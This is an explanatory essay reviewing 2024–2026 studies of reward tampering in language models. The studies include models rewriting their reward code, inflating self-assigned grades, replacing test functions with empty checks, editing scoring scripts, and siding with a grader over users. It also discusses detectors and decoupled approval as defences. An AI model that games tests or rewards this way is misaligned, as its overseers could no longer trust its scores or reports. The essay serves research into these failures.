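In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Anthropic researchers led by Carson Denison trained models on a series of increasingly gameable tasks, then put them in a new setting where they could rewrite their own reward function. Some models did so, although nobody had trained them to. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, note that this happened in under 1 per cent of attempts. Neither retraining the models not to game the earlier tasks nor training them to be harmless eliminated it.

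The researchers had trained these models to game their tasks but not to tamper, and the edits earned no reward in the new setting. The figure therefore measures how often the models tried tampering, not how often they would have tampered after more training there.

### Models that grade themselves

Africa and Ting gave models easier access to their feedback. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to judge whether film reviews were positive, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news stories in one sentence. In the Selfgrade condition, the model graded each of its answers between 0 and 1, and that grade was its reward. In the Honest condition, the model also graded itself, but its reward came from an external score. In the Control condition, it gave no grade.

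On summaries, Llama's reward in the Selfgrade condition rose to about 0.95, while its external score stayed near 0.05, compared with an external score of 0.20 in the Control condition. The average grade exceeded the average external score by 0.92 in the Selfgrade condition and by 0.55 in the Honest condition, where inflating the grade earned nothing. More than half of the Selfgrade gap can therefore be explained without an incentive to inflate grades. The external score also exaggerates the gap, because it counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary, and a good summary can use different words.

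Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic while inflating its grades. Correct answers earned no reward in the Selfgrade condition, so Mistral was more likely using arithmetic it already knew than treating honest work and inflation as two sources of reward, as Africa and Ting suggest a capable model may do. The experiment shows that training raises a grade when the grade is the reward. It provides little evidence about whether models would discover this kind of tampering on their own, because the researchers asked the model for the grade.

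### Write access to the tests

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Rui Wu and Ruixiang Tang trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on medium and hard programming problems. An answer earned a reward of 0.5 for compiling and 3 more for passing every test. The models could replace the function that ran the tests, though no prompt suggested it.

Both models went through the same three phases across five random seeds. For about ten steps, many answers replaced the test function, but the model's own solution failed the new checks. For the next fifteen or so steps, the models mostly tried to solve the problems. Then they went back to replacing the test function, this time with one that checked nothing, and this behavior came to dominate training.

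Wu and Tang call the first phase failed hacking, but the models may not have been trying to cheat. Programmers often write tests alongside their code, and a model with that habit would include checks its solution could fail, which a model trying to cheat would have no reason to do. If so, the models found the loophole by following good programming practice, and then learned from the reward to empty the tests.

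After training, Phi-4-mini tampered on 99.9 per cent of problems and Llama on 78.9 per cent. Copies trained without write access tampered on 2.5 and 1.9 per cent, respectively, when they were later given access. When the tests were secured, the Phi-4-mini that had learned to tamper solved 1.2 per cent of problems, compared with 15.2 per cent for the copy that had not.

The rewards explain much of this. A model whose code always compiles and solves 15 per cent of its problems earns about 0.95 per answer, while tampering earns 3.5. When Wu and Tang switched to easy and medium problems, Phi-4-mini did not tamper at any point, but Llama, which solved fewer of them, still returned to tampering. Both models started tampering sooner when the number of correct answers that could count towards each update was limited.

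They also tested a penalty for tampering. Using pairs of sentences that differed in whether they described taking a shortcut, they found a direction in the network's internal activity that correlated closely with tampering, and reduced the reward of answers that scored high on it. Tampering fell to 24.9 per cent for Phi-4-mini and 15.1 per cent for Llama. The penalty worked better than REALab's detector, which the agent learned to evade, but training lasted only 200 steps, so the models had less time to learn to evade it.

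### How the models learned to cheat

In Khalifa and colleagues' arithmetic puzzles, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, always by changing the puzzle into one it could solve. A 7-billion-parameter model that had first trained on worked examples cheated in 96 per cent of attempts, almost always by disabling the check. The models also differ in size, so the worked examples may not be the only reason for the difference.

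The researchers included cheating in those examples by accident. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the examples and sometimes cheated when it could not find a solution. The researchers followed the common practice of keeping every example that passed its tests, including some that cheated.

*Right in the Right Way* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on the same puzzles quickly produced a model that stopped doing the arithmetic and edited the test file instead. An added reward for resembling human answers discouraged this. The reward came from a second network that learned during training to distinguish human answers from the model's. The proposed explanation is that once cheating became common, this network recognised it as the model's work and gave it lower scores. REALab's detector could not adapt in this way.

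### Agents that edit the software around them

Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, tested agents that nobody had rewarded for tampering. They gave TinyLlama and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen chat model three machine-learning tasks and told them to improve a score, which was computed by a script in the agents' workspace. For both models, the agents edited the script in half of 240 episodes. When the researchers computed the score with a clean copy of the script kept elsewhere, none of the edits affected the score, but episodes took 25 to 31 per cent longer.

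The result for the clean copy is more informative than the 50 per cent rate. Each model ran in two agent designs, with half of the episodes in each, so the identical 50 per cent rate could mean that agents in one design always edited the script and agents in the other never did. Any change to the script also counted as an attempt, whatever its purpose. Even with the script secured, a scripted attacker succeeded in every episode by reading the test answers during training.

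*Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, by Xing Wang, Xiaoyi Zhang and Jie Shao, studies systems that improve by rewriting their own harness and keeping the versions that do well. Two altered lines in an otherwise harmless change could replace the measured accuracy with a perfect score. The researchers used a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to check for tampering in the published records of four such systems and a fifth whose agents edit only their workspaces. It flagged at least one edit in 18 to 85 per cent of rounds, depending on the system.

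These rates include more than reward tampering, because Wang, Zhang and Shao also count missing records and results credited to the wrong source, whether or not the change raised a score. In the system with the lowest rate, nearly half of the findings concerned wrong attribution. In a test on planted edits, Luna caught 75 per cent of the tampering and wrongly flagged 6.3 per cent of the harmless edits. At that rate, a round with ten harmless edits would have a 48 per cent chance of at least one false alarm if the errors were independent. The planted harmless edits resembled tampering, though, so ordinary ones may cause fewer false alarms.

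The flagged edits also persisted across rounds. In the two systems that ran for 80 to 100 rounds, the best final agents had inherited averages of 5.2 and 3.5 flagged edits, some from the first ten rounds. REALab prevented this kind of lasting corruption by resetting its blocks.

An agent can improve itself without access to its evaluator. In *Self-Harness* (2026), each model could edit only certain parts of its harness, and the evaluator stayed fixed. Pass rates still rose in all nine combinations of model and benchmark.

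### Found, taught or prompted?

None of these studies instructed a model to tamper, but they differ in how much help the models had.

| Experiment | What the agent could alter | Where the tampering came from |
|---|---|---|
| REALab | Blocks near the apples | Exploration from scratch |
| Denison and colleagues | Its reward code | Earlier training on gaming other tasks |
| Africa and Ting | Its own grade | A request for a grade, then reward for high ones |
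| Wu and Tang | The test function | Edits from the first steps, then reward |
| Khalifa and colleagues, no examples | Puzzle and tests | Exploration, in two of eight models |
| Khalifa and colleagues, with examples | Puzzle and tests | Cheating in about 1 per cent of examples |
| Atinafu and Cohen | The scoring script | An instruction to improve the score, with no training |

The REALab agent had to learn from scratch that it could move blocks. A language model already knows what a test file is, so it may edit one before receiving any reward, as Phi-4-mini and Llama did. Exploration still matters, because most models in the arithmetic puzzles never learned to cheat without examples.

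### Do the models want the grader's approval?

A model can tamper out of habit without caring about its score. Højmark and colleagues' promise-breaking test could not distinguish wanting reward from wanting to finish the task, but another of their tests uses coding style to do so.

They again fine-tuned two copies of a model on opposing sets of invented documents, this time about whether OpenAI's grader or users preferred a particular way of building a list in Python. Either style solves the task, so a difference between the copies shows whose preference the model follows. The documents had to give the grader and users opposing preferences because, in early trials that described only one party's preference, models inferred that the party they were trying to please shared it.

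The researchers tested four snapshots from o3's training, using three style choices and 14 coding tests. On average, later snapshots sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. When the documents set two parties other than the grader against each other, the preference changed comparatively little during training. The shift towards the grader was clear in two of the four main tests and mixed in the others.

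They also tested two models that had learned to modify their tests when Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained them on coding tasks. The one based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preferred way of building lists by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The one based on Kimi K2.5 shifted by 15 points, compared with 2. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so learning to tamper seems to have made these models more responsive to the grader in general.

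A model that changes its style to please a grader has the motive that the theory assumes, but it has not tampered, because the grader's score still reaches it unaltered. The promise-breaking results suggest that it may act on that motive against its developers' wishes. Højmark and colleagues did not test whether such a model would alter the grader if it could. On some tests, snapshots of o3 opened the grading script in up to a third of attempts, but reading the script is not tampering with it.

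The evidence comes from one training run and mostly short tasks. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents repeatedly before the method worked reliably, so a negative result on a new model would be hard to interpret.

### How artificial were the conditions?

Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to a loss of human control over AI. Three of the researchers scored each study on whether it measured what it claimed to, how fully it covered the property, and whether its results would hold elsewhere. They judged reward hacking "weakly plausible", a label for the quality of the evidence, not a probability.

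That judgement rests on Denison's experiment and a 2025 study of reasoning models. Uuk and colleagues object that the sequence of gameable tasks may never arise in ordinary training, and that neither study shows how readily the behaviour would appear without such conditions. No study in their review scored well on whether its results would carry over to real use. They also acknowledge that they favoured influential studies, so the review probably over-represents striking positive results.

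The review's search ended in August 2025, so it does not rate the 2026 experiments. Some of these are less open to the objection. The o3 snapshots came from a real training run, the audited harness changes from systems built for other purposes, and the contaminated examples from a common way of preparing data. Wu and Tang's experiment is still open to the objection because they gave their models write access on purpose.

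### Approval before the action

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published work on training a language model with decoupled approval. The closest work is MONA's experiments with language models, where approval was given without waiting for the outcome.

Decoupling alone would not have prevented the tampering in Wu and Tang's experiment. Even if the model submitted one answer and learned from the score of another, drawn separately, the program would still score the second answer by running it. If that answer contained an empty test function, it would earn the full 3.5. Only tampering answers would get the inflated score, which is the self-aggrandising case that the proofs exclude. An approver who read the answer without running it would avoid this, but would have to judge whether untested code works.

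Learning from human preferences has a similar problem. People compare pairs of the model's own responses, and a reward model learns from their choices. *Alignment Tampering* points out that if a model's biased responses are also its better ones, people will prefer them for their quality, but the reward model cannot separate quality from bias. Drawing the query separately would not cancel this error, because the bias is in the response that the person reads.
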